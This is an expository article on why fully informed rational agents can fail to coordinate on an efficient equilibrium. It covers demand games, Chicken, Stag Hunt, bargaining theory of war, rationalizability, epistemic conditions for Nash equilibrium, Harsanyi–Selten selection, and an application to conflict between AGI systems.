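# Equilibrium selection failure among fully informed rational agents

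## What does it mean for fully informed players to fail to settle on one equilibrium?

In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of choices that no player wants to depart from alone. Many games have several. An equilibrium selection failure happens when the players do not reach an efficient equilibrium, either because they act on different equilibria and their choices do not fit together, or because they all settle on an inefficient one. Ignorance and poor reasoning can cause this, but it can also happen to fully informed, rational players. For example, two negotiators may know every fact about their dispute, reason flawlessly and know the same of each other, yet reach no deal because each expected the other to give way. The problem arises in economics, the study of war and, more recently, research on how advanced AI systems would deal with one another.

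### Games, best replies and equilibria

In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash defines a game as a set of players, a finite set of "pure strategies" for each player, and a definite payment to every player for each combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan of action. If both players move only once, at the same time, a strategy is just a choice. The payments, or payoffs, represent everything a player cares about, so if Ann hates to see Bob suffer, her payoffs already include that.

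A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the best outcome, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest, so no player gains by deviating alone. For example, if everyone else drives on the left, Ann should too, and the same is true of the right, so both conventions are equilibria. An analyst can use this definition to check whether a proposed combination of strategies is an equilibrium, but it does not explain how players would reach an equilibrium or which one to expect when there are two.

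Players are "fully informed" when the game has complete information, meaning that every player's options and payoffs are common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob both know they are dividing 100, but Ann thinks Bob believes the sum is 80. She will expect him to demand less than he is about to. Common knowledge rules out mistaken beliefs like Ann's at every level.

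Complete information does not include knowledge of what the other player will choose. Ann can know everything about the game and still be unsure what Bob will do. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about the facts of the game.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. An outcome can be efficient without being an equilibrium, and vice versa.

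### Dividing a pie of 100

The Nash demand game shows the difficulty in a simple setting. Two players each demand a share of a pie of 100, at the same time and without talking. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. If they add up to more, both get nothing. *Reasonable Nash demand games* (2021) states the rule for any number of players and calls the simplest version by its common name, "divide-the-dollar".

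Every exact split is an equilibrium. Suppose Ann demands 60 and Bob 40. If Ann asks for more, the demands total more than 100 and she gets nothing, and if she asks for less, she gets less. The same holds for Bob, and for any other pair of demands that adds up to 100, such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. With whole-number demands, there are 101 of these equilibria, all efficient, and Ann and Bob rank them in opposite order.

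There is one more Nash equilibrium, in which both players demand 100 and get nothing. Neither can do better by changing only their own demand. If Bob demands 100, any positive demand of Ann's clashes with his, and a demand of zero gets her nothing. The same holds for Bob if Ann demands 100. Yet both would prefer any split that gives each of them something.

Suppose Ann thinks it 90 percent likely that Bob will ask for 40 and 10 percent likely that he will ask for 50. Asking for 60 then earns her 54 on average, while asking for 50 earns her a certain 50, so she asks for 60. Bob expects the same of Ann and also asks for 60, so they lose the pie. Neither miscalculated or misread the rules, and each made the best demand given what they expected. Mismatched expectations can also lead players to ask for too little, as when two cautious players each ask for 40, get it, and leave 20 unclaimed.

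### Three smaller games

The demand game combines features that three standard two-choice games show separately. In each table cell, Ann's payoff is listed first and Bob's second.

In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but cannot reach each other to agree on a place. Ann prefers the ballet, and Bob prefers the prize fight.

| | Bob: ballet | Bob: fight |
|---|---|---|
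| **Ann: ballet** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: fight** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Meeting at the ballet and meeting at the fight are both equilibria. The players still disagree over which equilibrium to play, but each has only two options. Uncertainty about where the other will go can be enough to keep them from meeting. Ann does best at the ballet whenever she thinks the chance of finding Bob there is above 40 percent, so if she considers both places equally likely, she goes to the ballet. Bob, equally uncertain about Ann, goes to the fight.

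Chicken adds the danger of a crash. Two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or dare. The payoffs here and in the next table come from Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which uses them to illustrate failures of cooperation.

| | Bob: swerve | Bob: dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann: dare** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

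In the two equilibria where neither driver randomises, one driver dares and the other swerves. A driver who swerves when the other dares loses 1, while a crash loses each driver 10, so daring is the better choice only if the other driver swerves with a probability above 90 percent. If Ann and Bob each put that probability at 95 percent, each expects a payoff of 0.45 from daring and −0.05 from swerving, so both dare and each loses 10.

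In Stag Hunt, the players don't disagree about which equilibrium is better. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can hunt a hare alone.

| | Bob: stag | Bob: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann: hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both players prefer the first. But a rational hunter who expects the other to hunt hare will also hunt hare, because a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more likely than not to join in.

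### Two different failures

The word "failure" covers two different situations. In miscoordination, the players expect different equilibria and act accordingly, so their combined actions are not an equilibrium. Examples are the two demands of 60, the crash in Chicken, and the couple at separate events. In the other situation, the players coordinate on a bad equilibrium, as when both hunters settle for hare.

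Miscoordination differs from a shared bad equilibrium in whether either player would change their choice after seeing the other's, assuming the other's stayed fixed. If Ann saw that Bob had demanded 60, she would cut her demand to 40. In the hunting example, if she saw Bob set out for hare, she would change nothing. Miscoordination requires at least one player to have put too much weight on a choice the other did not make, whereas a shared bad equilibrium persists even when both players' expectations are perfectly accurate.

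Bad equilibria also differ in how strongly they discourage a player from deviating. The pair (100, 100) in the demand game is a weak equilibrium, because a player who asks for less loses nothing and gains if the other also lowers their demand enough. In Stag Hunt, a hunter who alone switches from hare to stag loses his hare.

### Why rational parties fight

The same questions arise with higher stakes in the theory of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that wars are costly but still recur. Since both sides know in advance that fighting will destroy something, they should be able to find a settlement that gives each at least what it expects from war and lets them share what they save by not fighting. An explanation of war between rational leaders therefore has to include what stops them from reaching such a settlement.

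Fearon gives an example in which two parties can agree to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50 percent chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, less $20), so any division that gives each side at least $31 is better for both than war. In general, if state A wins with probability p, war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, and the prize is worth 1, then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists as long as there is some true probability of victory, the leaders are not risk-seeking, and the parties can divide the prize finely enough.

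Fearon finds three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal that avoids war. First, they may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. If each side is sure of victory and values war at $80, no division of $100 will satisfy both. Talking may not help, because a weak state gains by sounding strong. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which both prefer some deal to war but one would have an incentive to break it later. For example, a declining state may attack a rising one now because the rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Third, the prize may be indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy.

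Fearon thought indivisibility the weakest of these. States can pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate building contracts. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, and Clifton retells a case of Powell's that shows why. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. One would win a war with a probability of 60 percent, and war costs each of them 20, so fighting is worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker. If they instead award the whole territory by a lottery with the same odds, they expect 60 and 40, and both do better than by fighting. The arrangement can still fail, because the loser of the draw may decide to fight after all.

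Suppose all of these obstacles are gone. Both parties to the $100 dispute know the odds and the costs, they can divide the money to the dollar, and any agreement they sign will hold. Both still prefer any of 39 whole-dollar divisions to war. Fearon's argument proves that this range exists, but it doesn't determine which division they will choose. If one side holds out for $65 and the other for $60, each expecting the other to lower its demand, they fight.

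### Adding miscoordination to the list

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) took up this gap in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. They asked whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would avoid destructive conflict on their own. Their classification, in the second part of the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, covers any agents who maximise expected utility, human or artificial. They note that Fearon's classification assumes agents coordinate on a Pareto-optimal equilibrium whenever one exists, while theirs assumes only that each agent does the best it can given its own expectations.

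They define costly conflict as inefficiency after the fact, meaning there was another outcome that everyone involved would have preferred. They then divide its causes by whether the conflict is compatible with equilibrium, which means it can be described as a case where the agents know each other's strategies exactly (private information aside) and each plays a best reply.

| Cause of costly conflict | Compatible with equilibrium? | Example |
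|---|---|---|
| Private information that its holder cannot or will not disclose | Yes | A country attacks because it underrates its rival's will to fight |
| Inability to commit to a cooperative outcome | Yes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Indivisible stakes and no way to randomise | Yes | A holy site that only one side can hold |
| An efficient equilibrium exists but the agents play another | Yes | Both hunt hare |
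| Miscoordination | No | Both drivers dare in Chicken |
| Perceived risk of "cooperation-punishers" | No | An agent refuses all cooperation because the other might punish cooperators |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, in the second row, two prisoners would be better off if both kept quiet, but each does better by informing, whatever the other does. The game has a single, bad equilibrium, so the prisoners need a contract rather than a way to select among equilibria.

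The argument that the list is complete starts from games of complete information. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that agents who can make commitments conditional on each other's, and who can tie their choices to a shared random draw, can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium of such a game is bad, the agents must lack either the ability to make such commitments or the shared draw. All the equilibria can also be bad because private information stays private. In all other games, a good equilibrium exists, and agents can miss it only by settling on a worse one or by not being in equilibrium at all. Rational agents can be out of equilibrium because an agent can maximise expected utility while wrongly predicting what the others will do.

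Clifton and colleagues call this argument informal and allow for a few implausible exceptions. They also think two of their own entries are improbable. One is the last row, where an agent fears a counterpart who would punish conditional cooperators but treat outright defectors no worse than usual. The other is the shared bad equilibrium, which they call unlikely without much argument. The Stag Hunt is some reason to hesitate about that, because under its payoffs a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt stag is right to stay with hare. They take miscoordination more seriously. Their central example is two agents who each commit in advance to accepting only certain settlements and whose commitments turn out to be incompatible.

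Their definition is also blunt, as they acknowledge. It puts two players who demand 40 each and waste 20 in the same category as two who demand 60 each and lose everything, since both pairs behaved inefficiently.

### The claim in dispute

Fearon's account of private information assumes that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about its likely outcome, a principle he takes from the economist John Harsanyi. Leaders might disagree about who would win a war because nationalist feeling distorts their judgement, because the world is complicated and their analysts read it differently, or because each side has information that the other lacks. Fearon accepts only the last as a fully rational disagreement. On this view, analysts who study identical evidence and reach different odds do so because their reasoning is limited.

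Taken further, the principle suggests that ideally rational agents would never fight through misperception. If they have the same facts, their expectations should converge, and they should then be able to take one of the deals in the bargaining range. In their introduction, Clifton and colleagues mention a related idea, that sufficiently advanced AI systems would be extremely good at cooperating with each other. The researcher Allan Dafoe named this the "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis."

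Games of complete information with several equilibria are a hard test of the claim, because players have nothing about the world to misperceive. In the demand game, both players know the size of the pie, the rules and each other's preferences, so each can be wrong only about what the other will demand. Fearon applies Harsanyi's principle to the outcome of a war, about which both sides could in principle pool their evidence. Bob's demand differs because he chooses it partly by guessing what Ann will demand, while she is guessing what he will demand.

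When two such players collide by each demanding 60, a defender of the claim can reply in two ways. One is to say that wrongly forecasting someone's decision is not a misperception. The claim then remains literally true, but rational agents still fight. The other is to count the wrong forecast as a misperception, but the defender must then explain what Ann or Bob overlooked. It can't be a fact about the game, because both players know all of those. It also isn't enough to add that each knows the other is rational, because a rational player may hold an expectation to which demanding 60 is a best reply.

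## Why does common knowledge of rationality not select an equilibrium?

A rational player makes the best reply to what she expects, so rationality can bring two players to the same equilibrium only if it also determines what they expect. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently showed that when the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, each player will choose a "rationalizable" strategy. Every equilibrium strategy is rationalizable, but other strategies often are too, and even players who both choose equilibrium strategies may choose them from different equilibria.

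### What Ann can infer about Bob

Bernheim took his idea of rationality from the statistician Leonard Savage. A rational person assigns probabilities to whatever she is unsure of, keeps those probabilities consistent with everything she knows, and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. To apply this to games, Bernheim assumed that players treat each other's choices as uncertain events, and that the payoffs and all players' rationality in Savage's sense are common knowledge.

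These premises limit what Ann may believe about Bob. Her conjecture is the set of probabilities she assigns to his choices. Since she knows he is rational, she must assign zero probability to any choice that would be a mistake whatever he believed. Since she knows that he knows she is rational, she also can't explain his choice by supposing that he expects such a mistake from her. The same reasoning applies at every further level of knowledge. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to a conjecture that satisfies all of these restrictions.

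None of the tests compares Ann's conjecture with what Bob will actually do, which she can't see when she chooses. Bernheim concluded that a choice in this position is rational if consistent beliefs can justify it, even if another choice would have turned out better.

He also rejected the idea that players drift towards equilibrium as prices do in a market. A single choice leaves no time for adjustment. If the players know they will meet again, the series of meetings is a new, larger game, in which they have to choose their strategies without seeing each other's.

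### Eliminating strategies round by round

We can find the rationalizable strategies by repeated deletion, without inspecting an endless chain of beliefs. The first round deletes every strategy that is not a best reply to any conjecture about what the other players will do. Each later round does the same, using only conjectures about the strategies that remain, until there is nothing left to delete. Bernheim proved that, under mild mathematical conditions, the survivors are exactly the rationalizable strategies. With two players, the procedure amounts to repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies, meaning those that some other strategy, or some random mixture of strategies, beats whatever the other player does.

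Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, explain why the rounds of elimination match the levels of knowledge. A rational player uses only strategies that survive round one. If she also knows the other player is rational, she expects only those strategies from him, so she uses only strategies that survive round two, and so on. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, proved this formally. They also proved that common knowledge of rationality rules out no strategy that survives every round, because a player could hold beliefs that fit this common knowledge and make the strategy optimal.

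In some games this procedure does select an equilibrium. Bernheim considers firms that each decide how much to produce without seeing the others' decisions, in a market where the price falls as total output rises. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two firms, the price is 130 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. To maximize profit, a firm subtracts its rival's output from 120 and makes half of the remainder. No belief about its rival justifies making more than 60, the monopoly output. A firm that knows its rival will make at most 60 should make at least 30, and a firm that knows its rival will make at least 30 should make at most 45. Common knowledge of rationality lets the firms continue this reasoning indefinitely, which narrows the range to 40, the equilibrium output.

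With a third firm, the procedure stops before it reaches a single output. If two firms make 60 each, they fill the market, and the third firm's best reply is to make nothing. Every output from 0 to 60 therefore stays rationalizable. The game still has only one equilibrium, in which each firm makes 30, but rational players can fail to reach it.

Games with several equilibria often have no strategies to delete. Hammond (1991) proves in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour* that any strategy used in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable. The two strategies in an equilibrium are best replies to each other, so both survive the first round of deletion. Since both are still available in the second round, they survive it for the same reason, and so on in every later round.

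Every option in Battle of the Sexes, Chicken and Stag Hunt belongs to some equilibrium, so common knowledge of rationality rules none of them out. Hammond notes that any pair of choices in Battle of the Sexes is therefore rationalizable, and he explains two ways the players could fail to meet. If Ann is at the ballet and Bob is at the fight, each may have hoped for the equilibrium they preferred. If Ann is at the fight and Bob is at the ballet, each may have feared that the other would insist on their own preference.

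In the Nash demand game, all 101 whole-number demands survive, because each is one side of a split that adds up to exactly 100. Pearce proposed a stricter standard for players who are known to be cautious as well as rational. As Hammond presents it, a cautious player gives at least a small probability to every strategy not yet ruled out. A cautious Ann would never demand 0, because demanding 1 can't do worse and will probably do better. Once both players have ruled out 0, a demand of 100 can no longer succeed, so neither has any reason to make it. This eliminates the equilibrium in which both demand everything, but it leaves every demand from 1 to 99, because each is the best reply for a player who is almost certain that the other will demand exactly the rest.

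Tan and Werlang's result connects extra layers of reasoning to extra rounds of deleting strategies. If no round deletes anything, a player who can reason through a thousand layers learns no more about the other player's demand than one who stops at the first.

### Demands of 40, 50 or 60

Suppose Ann and Bob may each demand only 40, 50 or 60 from the pie of 100. Ann thinks Bob will demand 40 with probability 0.7, 50 with probability 0.1 and 60 with probability 0.2. The table lists what she would receive in each case.

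| Ann's demand | If Bob demands 40 (0.7) | If Bob demands 50 (0.1) | If Bob demands 60 (0.2) | Ann's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

Ann demands 60. Bob has the same conjecture about her as she has about him and also demands 60, so both get nothing. Letting them demand any whole number would not prevent this, since 60 would still be the best reply to the same conjecture.

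Ann takes the risk into account when she demands 60. She sees a 30 percent chance of leaving with nothing, and she gives a 20 percent chance to the demand that Bob actually makes. Her decision is also close, because she would no longer demand 60 if she thought the chance of Bob demanding 40 was below two-thirds.

Could she hold this conjecture while knowing that Bob is rational? She could if each demand she considers possible is a best reply to something Bob might believe:

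- If Bob is sure that Ann will demand 60, his best reply is 40, because anything higher gets him nothing.
- If he is sure that she will demand 50, his best reply is 50.
- If he is sure that she will demand 40, his best reply is 60.

Bob must also be able to hold these beliefs rationally about a rational Ann. He can, because they involve only demands of 40, 50 and 60, each of which Ann can justify in the same way. She thinks Bob may demand 40 because he may expect her to demand 60. He may expect that because he may think she expects him to demand 40. She can extend this chain indefinitely without attributing an error to anyone.

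*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) calls sets of strategies like these "best reply sets", meaning that every strategy in the set is a best reply to some belief about the other players' strategies in the set. All strategies in such a set are rationalizable. Common knowledge of rationality therefore allows all nine combinations of demands, including the one in which both players ask for 60.

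### What the players would need to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) asked what players would have to know to be in equilibrium. They start with the case where each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the other will choose. The players' choices then form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the other. But players who choose at the same time usually don't know each other's choices.

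Their main result for two players replaces knowledge of choices with knowledge of conjectures. To "know" something here means to give it probability 1. The theorem has three premises:

- Each player knows both players' payoffs.
- Each player knows that both are rational.
- Each player knows both conjectures, meaning the probabilities that Ann gives to Bob's choices and those that Bob gives to Ann's.

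If all three hold, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, which may be mixed. The probabilities in such a mixed equilibrium describe Ann's uncertainty about which demand Bob will make. Bob himself makes a definite demand, and neither player has to randomize.

Ann knows Bob's payoffs, his conjecture about her, and that he is rational, so any demand she thinks he might make must be a best reply to his conjecture. Likewise, any demand Bob thinks Ann might make must be a best reply to her conjecture. Every demand with positive probability in one conjecture is therefore a best reply to the other, which is the definition of a mixed equilibrium.

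Ann and Bob satisfy the premises about payoffs and rationality in the 40/50/60 game, but they don't know each other's conjectures. If Ann learned that Bob gave her demands probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, she could work out that he would demand 60, so she would drop her own conjecture and demand 40. If Bob had learned nothing, he would still demand 60 and they would have a deal. But if each privately learned the other's original conjecture, both would cut their demands to 40 and leave 20 unclaimed, because each would be relying on a conjecture the other had dropped.

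Knowing the game and that Bob is rational is not enough to identify his conjecture, because many conjectures are compatible with both. Further levels of the same knowledge don't identify it either. Aumann and Brandenburger's two-player theorem assumes only one level of knowledge of payoffs, rationality and conjectures. Game theorists had often suggested that equilibrium depends on common knowledge, and Tan and Werlang's version of the theorem assumed common knowledge of all three. Both versions rely on the players knowing each other's conjectures, which they might not know even with common knowledge of everything else.

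Dekel and Gul stress how strong this premise is. If Ann and Bob are both certain of the same pair of conjectures, they must be right, because each knows their own conjecture. On ordinary matters, two people can both be certain of the same thing and be wrong.

Aumann and Brandenburger describe how a player might come to know another's conjecture. If a woman buying a car knows that the salesman relies on statistics about how customers bargain, and she has seen the same statistics, then she knows what he expects of her. They offer this example only to show that such knowledge is possible, and they admit that it has weaknesses. The example also depends on a record of past bargains, which is not part of the game. Dekel and Gul conclude that the need for such knowledge casts some doubt on the use of Nash equilibrium even in two-player games, unless theories of learning or evolution can give it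 another foundation.

The theorem also does not select among equilibria. Aumann and Brandenburger show that for any Nash equilibrium of a game, there can be players whose knowledge meets the conditions and whose conjectures form that equilibrium. For example, Ann and Bob can satisfy every premise whether they both expect Ann to get 60 and Bob 40 or both expect an equal split.

Knowing each other's conjectures wouldn't guarantee a deal either. If the probabilities in the example were slightly different, each player might think the other will demand 40 with probability 2/3, 50 with probability 2/15 and 60 with probability 1/5. A demand of 40 is still worth 40. A demand of 50 succeeds with probability 4/5 and a demand of 60 with probability 2/3, so each of these is also worth 40. All three demands are best replies, so these conjectures form a mixed equilibrium, and Ann and Bob can know them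 without having any reason to revise them. Because Ann knows that Bob is indifferent, she can't work out which demand he will make. The theorem guarantees only that their conjectures are in equilibrium, so both may still demand 60 and get nothing.

### Three or more players

With a third player, expectations can diverge in more ways. Bernheim points out that a player may expect her two opponents to follow different equilibria. For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Carol divide 100. In one equilibrium Ann gets 30, Bob 50 and Carol 20. In another, Ann gets 30, Bob 20 and Carol 50. If Ann expects Bob to follow the second equilibrium and Carol the first, she expects each of them to demand 20, so she will demand 60, which is not her share in either equilibrium.

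Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem also needs stronger premises when there are more than two players. In a two-player game, only Ann has a conjecture about Bob. In a three-player game, Ann and Carol both have one, and if theirs differ, no single set of probabilities can be treated as Bob's mixed strategy. The theorem therefore requires that the players have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information, and that their conjectures are common knowledge. Each player must also know the payoffs and that everyone is rational. Under these conditions, all the other players share the same conjecture about what each player might do, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

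Aumann and Brandenburger show that agreement about how likely each player is to make each choice does not by itself guarantee an equilibrium. In a version of their example, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if they match, and Bob wins if they don't. Carol can take a sure payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if she is right and nothing otherwise. Everyone agrees that Ann is equally likely to show heads or tails, and that Bob is too. But Carol also thinks their choices are linked and will match three times out of four. The bet is then worth 2.25 to her, so she takes it.

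Carol's choice is rational, and the game, everyone's rationality and all the conjectures can be common knowledge, yet the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, Ann's and Bob's choices are independent, so they match only half the time. The bet is then worth 1.5, and Carol should take the sure 2. A common prior, together with common knowledge of the conjectures, would exclude her belief, but economists disagree about whether rational players must have a common prior. A common prior is also not enough without common knowledge of the conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger construct cases in which the players have a common prior and know each other's conjectures to any finite number of levels, yet are not in equilibrium.

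Theorists also disagree about whether beliefs like Carol's are reasonable. Bernheim excluded them, arguing that players who choose separately can't influence one another. Brandenburger and Dekel replied that players' choices may have common causes that the game's description omits. For instance, Ann and Bob might both be reacting to the same news.

### Are such beliefs arbitrary?

A conjecture of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 can be rational even if it seems arbitrary or improbable. To rule it out, Ann would have to point to something she knows that contradicts it. Bernheim did have some sympathy with the worry that such conjectures are arbitrary. He attributed the extreme outputs in the market with three or more firms to extreme and perhaps improbable conjectures, and he thought the large number of rationalizable strategies was a severe problem for predicting behaviour.

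She can't point to the rules, the payoffs or Bob's rationality, since all three demands are compatible with them. A principle that rational players always use equilibrium strategies wouldn't help her either, because 40, 50 and 60 each belong to an equilibrium. Bernheim also doubted that the principle follows from rationality. He imagined playing a game against his reader, each wondering whether the other would choose the conventional Nash strategy or try to outguess a conventional opponent, and wrote that the question was "one of psychology, not rationality."

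Ann might instead base her expectation on what people like Bob usually do. Bernheim discusses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without arranging a place. Two natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, so people of similar background generally find each other. If a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place is the obvious choice. Shared habits can support a shared expectation, but they are facts about the players' culture, and two people can know everything about a game and each other's rationality without sharing any such habits.

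If Ann has no evidence of this kind, she might use a neutral rule and treat all three of Bob's demands as equally likely. Demanding 40 is then worth 40 to her, demanding 50 about 33, and demanding 60 only 20, so she asks for 40. If Bob follows the same rule, he also asks for 40, and they waste 20. The rule also fails if the players know that they are both using it. Ann could then predict that Bob will ask for 40, and her best reply would be 60. If Bob made the same prediction about her, both would ask for 60 and get nothing.

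Certainty that Bob will demand 50 would avoid these problems, but Ann can't derive it from his rationality, just as she can't derive the figure of 0.7. If each were certain that the other would demand 50, both would be right. They would also be right if both were certain that she would demand 60 and he would demand 40, or the reverse. Players can keep using a rule for forming expectations once it is common knowledge only if it leads them to an equilibrium, and all three of these splits are equilibria. Theorists who believe that a game has a unique rational solution therefore need another principle to choose among the equilibria.

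## Is there one correct equilibrium that all perfect reasoners would find?

If several demands are rational, Ann can't deduce Bob's demand from his rationality. But perhaps only one is rational, and she could identify it if she had the right theory of rational play. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book brought game theory to economists, suggested looking for such a theory indirectly, by assuming that it exists and working out what it must be like. Nash took this approach in his 1950 doctoral thesis, assuming that "a rational prediction should be unique." Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) note in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that this interpretation of equilibrium appears in none of his other publications.

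### From a unique answer to an equilibrium

Suppose rationality requires each player to make one particular demand. Perfect reasoners can work out both demands, so Ann and Bob each know what the other will demand. If Ann's demand were not a best reply to Bob's, she would do better with a different demand, so rationality could not have required it. The same is true of Bob's demand, so the two demands must form a Nash equilibrium.

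On this view, players deduce each other's choices instead of guessing them. They can do this because each player can repeat the other's reasoning, an idea game theorists call the transparency of reason. If the argument is right, when two players both demand 60, at least one of them has missed the correct answer, and better reasoning would have prevented the clash.

However, the argument assumes there is a unique answer. Bonanno (1991), in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information*, states the field's basic tenet with the same condition, that if a rational solution exists, it must be a Nash equilibrium. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, asks how a rational prediction could be unique in a game with several equilibria.

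He also shows that if the theory is allowed to recommend several choices to each player, the most permissive version recommends every rationalizable strategy, which in the demand game means every demand.

Risse (2000) examined the transparency argument and several other defences of Nash equilibrium in *What Is Rational About Nash Equilibria?* and concluded that they "either fail entirely or have a very limited scope." One of his objections is that an equilibrium only discourages a player from deviating alone. If Ann and Bob can follow each other's reasoning, each may see that the other would deviate too, and they may abandon an equilibrium together when both gain. In the demand game, this objection applies only to the equilibrium in which both ask for 100. No joint move away from an efficient split, such as 60–40, benefits both players, so the objection does not help them choose among the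 efficient splits.

Bicchieri (1988), in *Strategic behavior and counterfactuals*, adds that game theorists usually assume players' beliefs about each other are correct without explaining how they become correct. A theory that selected one equilibrium in every game, and that every player knew, would explain this.

### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published the most ambitious attempt to identify one correct equilibrium. As van Damme describes it, they wanted a theory that applies to every game, recommends a single strategy to each player, and gives nobody a reason to deviate. The solution can depend only on the game's mathematical structure, so the history of the dispute and the names of the options are irrelevant.

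They compared equilibria in two ways, which conflict in this version of the Stag Hunt:

| | Bob: stag | Bob: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Ann: hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Each hunter gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare, so payoff dominance favours stag.

Risk dominance compares equilibria by what players would lose by deviating alone. A hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium (9 − 8) and 7 by leaving the hare equilibrium (7 − 0). In a game with two players and two options each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of deviation losses. Here the products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 7 × 7 = 49 for hare, so hare risk-dominates stag. In the earlier Stag Hunt, every deviation loss was 1, so neither equilibrium risk-dominated the other.

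The products reflect how confident the hunters need to be. Ann should hunt stag only if she thinks there is more than a 7/8 chance that Bob will too. If she puts the chance at 80 percent, hunting stag gets her 7.2 on average, while hunting hare gets her 7.8.

Harsanyi and Selten derived the product rule for these small games from four axioms. One is that the comparison should depend only on which choices are best replies to which beliefs. Suppose each player receives an extra 1,000 whenever the other hunts stag. Because Ann's own choice doesn't affect whether she receives the bonus, her best replies stay the same. The products are still 1 and 49, so hare still risk-dominates, even though hunting stag together now pays 1,009 each and hunting hare together still pays 7.

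When the criteria conflicted, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance because, they argued, rational players can rely on each other's collective rationality. They therefore selected stag. Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing, and Harsanyi and Selten conceded in a postscript that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality must build it into the definition. A player who is rational only in that she makes the best reply to her expectations has no reason to assume payoff dominance.

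### The tracing procedure

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance through a "tracing procedure". It models players who believe that one of two equilibria is the solution but do not know which. The players mentally adjust their expectations until those expectations match their plans.

The procedure begins with each player's initial expectations about the other. In the 9/8/7 game, Bob supposes that Ann gives some probability to the stag equilibrium and chooses her best reply. He doesn't know her probability, so he treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She would hunt stag only if her probability were above 7/8, so he puts the chance that she will at 1/8. She reasons about him in the same way.

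Each player then makes a plan based on a weighted average of these initial expectations and the other player's current plan. The weight on the current plan starts at 0 and rises to 1. With initial expectations of 1/8, both hunters plan to hunt hare from the start and have no reason to change at any point, so the procedure ends at hare.

The procedure can also resolve conflicting plans. Suppose Ann had started out 95 percent sure that Bob would hunt stag, while Bob thought it only 50 percent likely that Ann would. She would plan to hunt stag and he would plan to hunt hare. Ann would switch to hare once the weight on Bob's plan reached about 8 percent, but Bob would switch to stag only if the weight on Ann's plan reached 75 percent. Ann would therefore switch first, and both would hunt hare.

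This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the beliefs the players start with. Treating all of Ann's possible probabilities as equally likely is a convention, and common knowledge of rationality does not require Bob to adopt it. The economist Werner Güth proposed a different starting point for games with more than two players.

### Adding a little doubt

Another approach is to make the players slightly uncertain about the game and study what happens as the uncertainty disappears. Nash applied it to the demand game in 1953. In his version, the chance that two demands are compatible falls smoothly as the demands grow, instead of dropping abruptly from one to zero.

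Suppose Ann and Bob are slightly unsure how large the pie is, and assign the same probabilities to its possible sizes. A player who asks for one more unit gains it if there is still a deal, but takes on a higher risk of losing their whole share. The added risk depends only on the total of the two demands, so it is the same whoever asks for more. The player with the larger share has more to lose from it. At a split of 60–40, a risk just large enough to stop Bob from asking for more is too large for Ann, who would do better to ask for less. Both are content only when their demands are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, their demands approach 50 each. For bargaining problems of other shapes, Nash's method selects the division with the largest product of the two players' gains.

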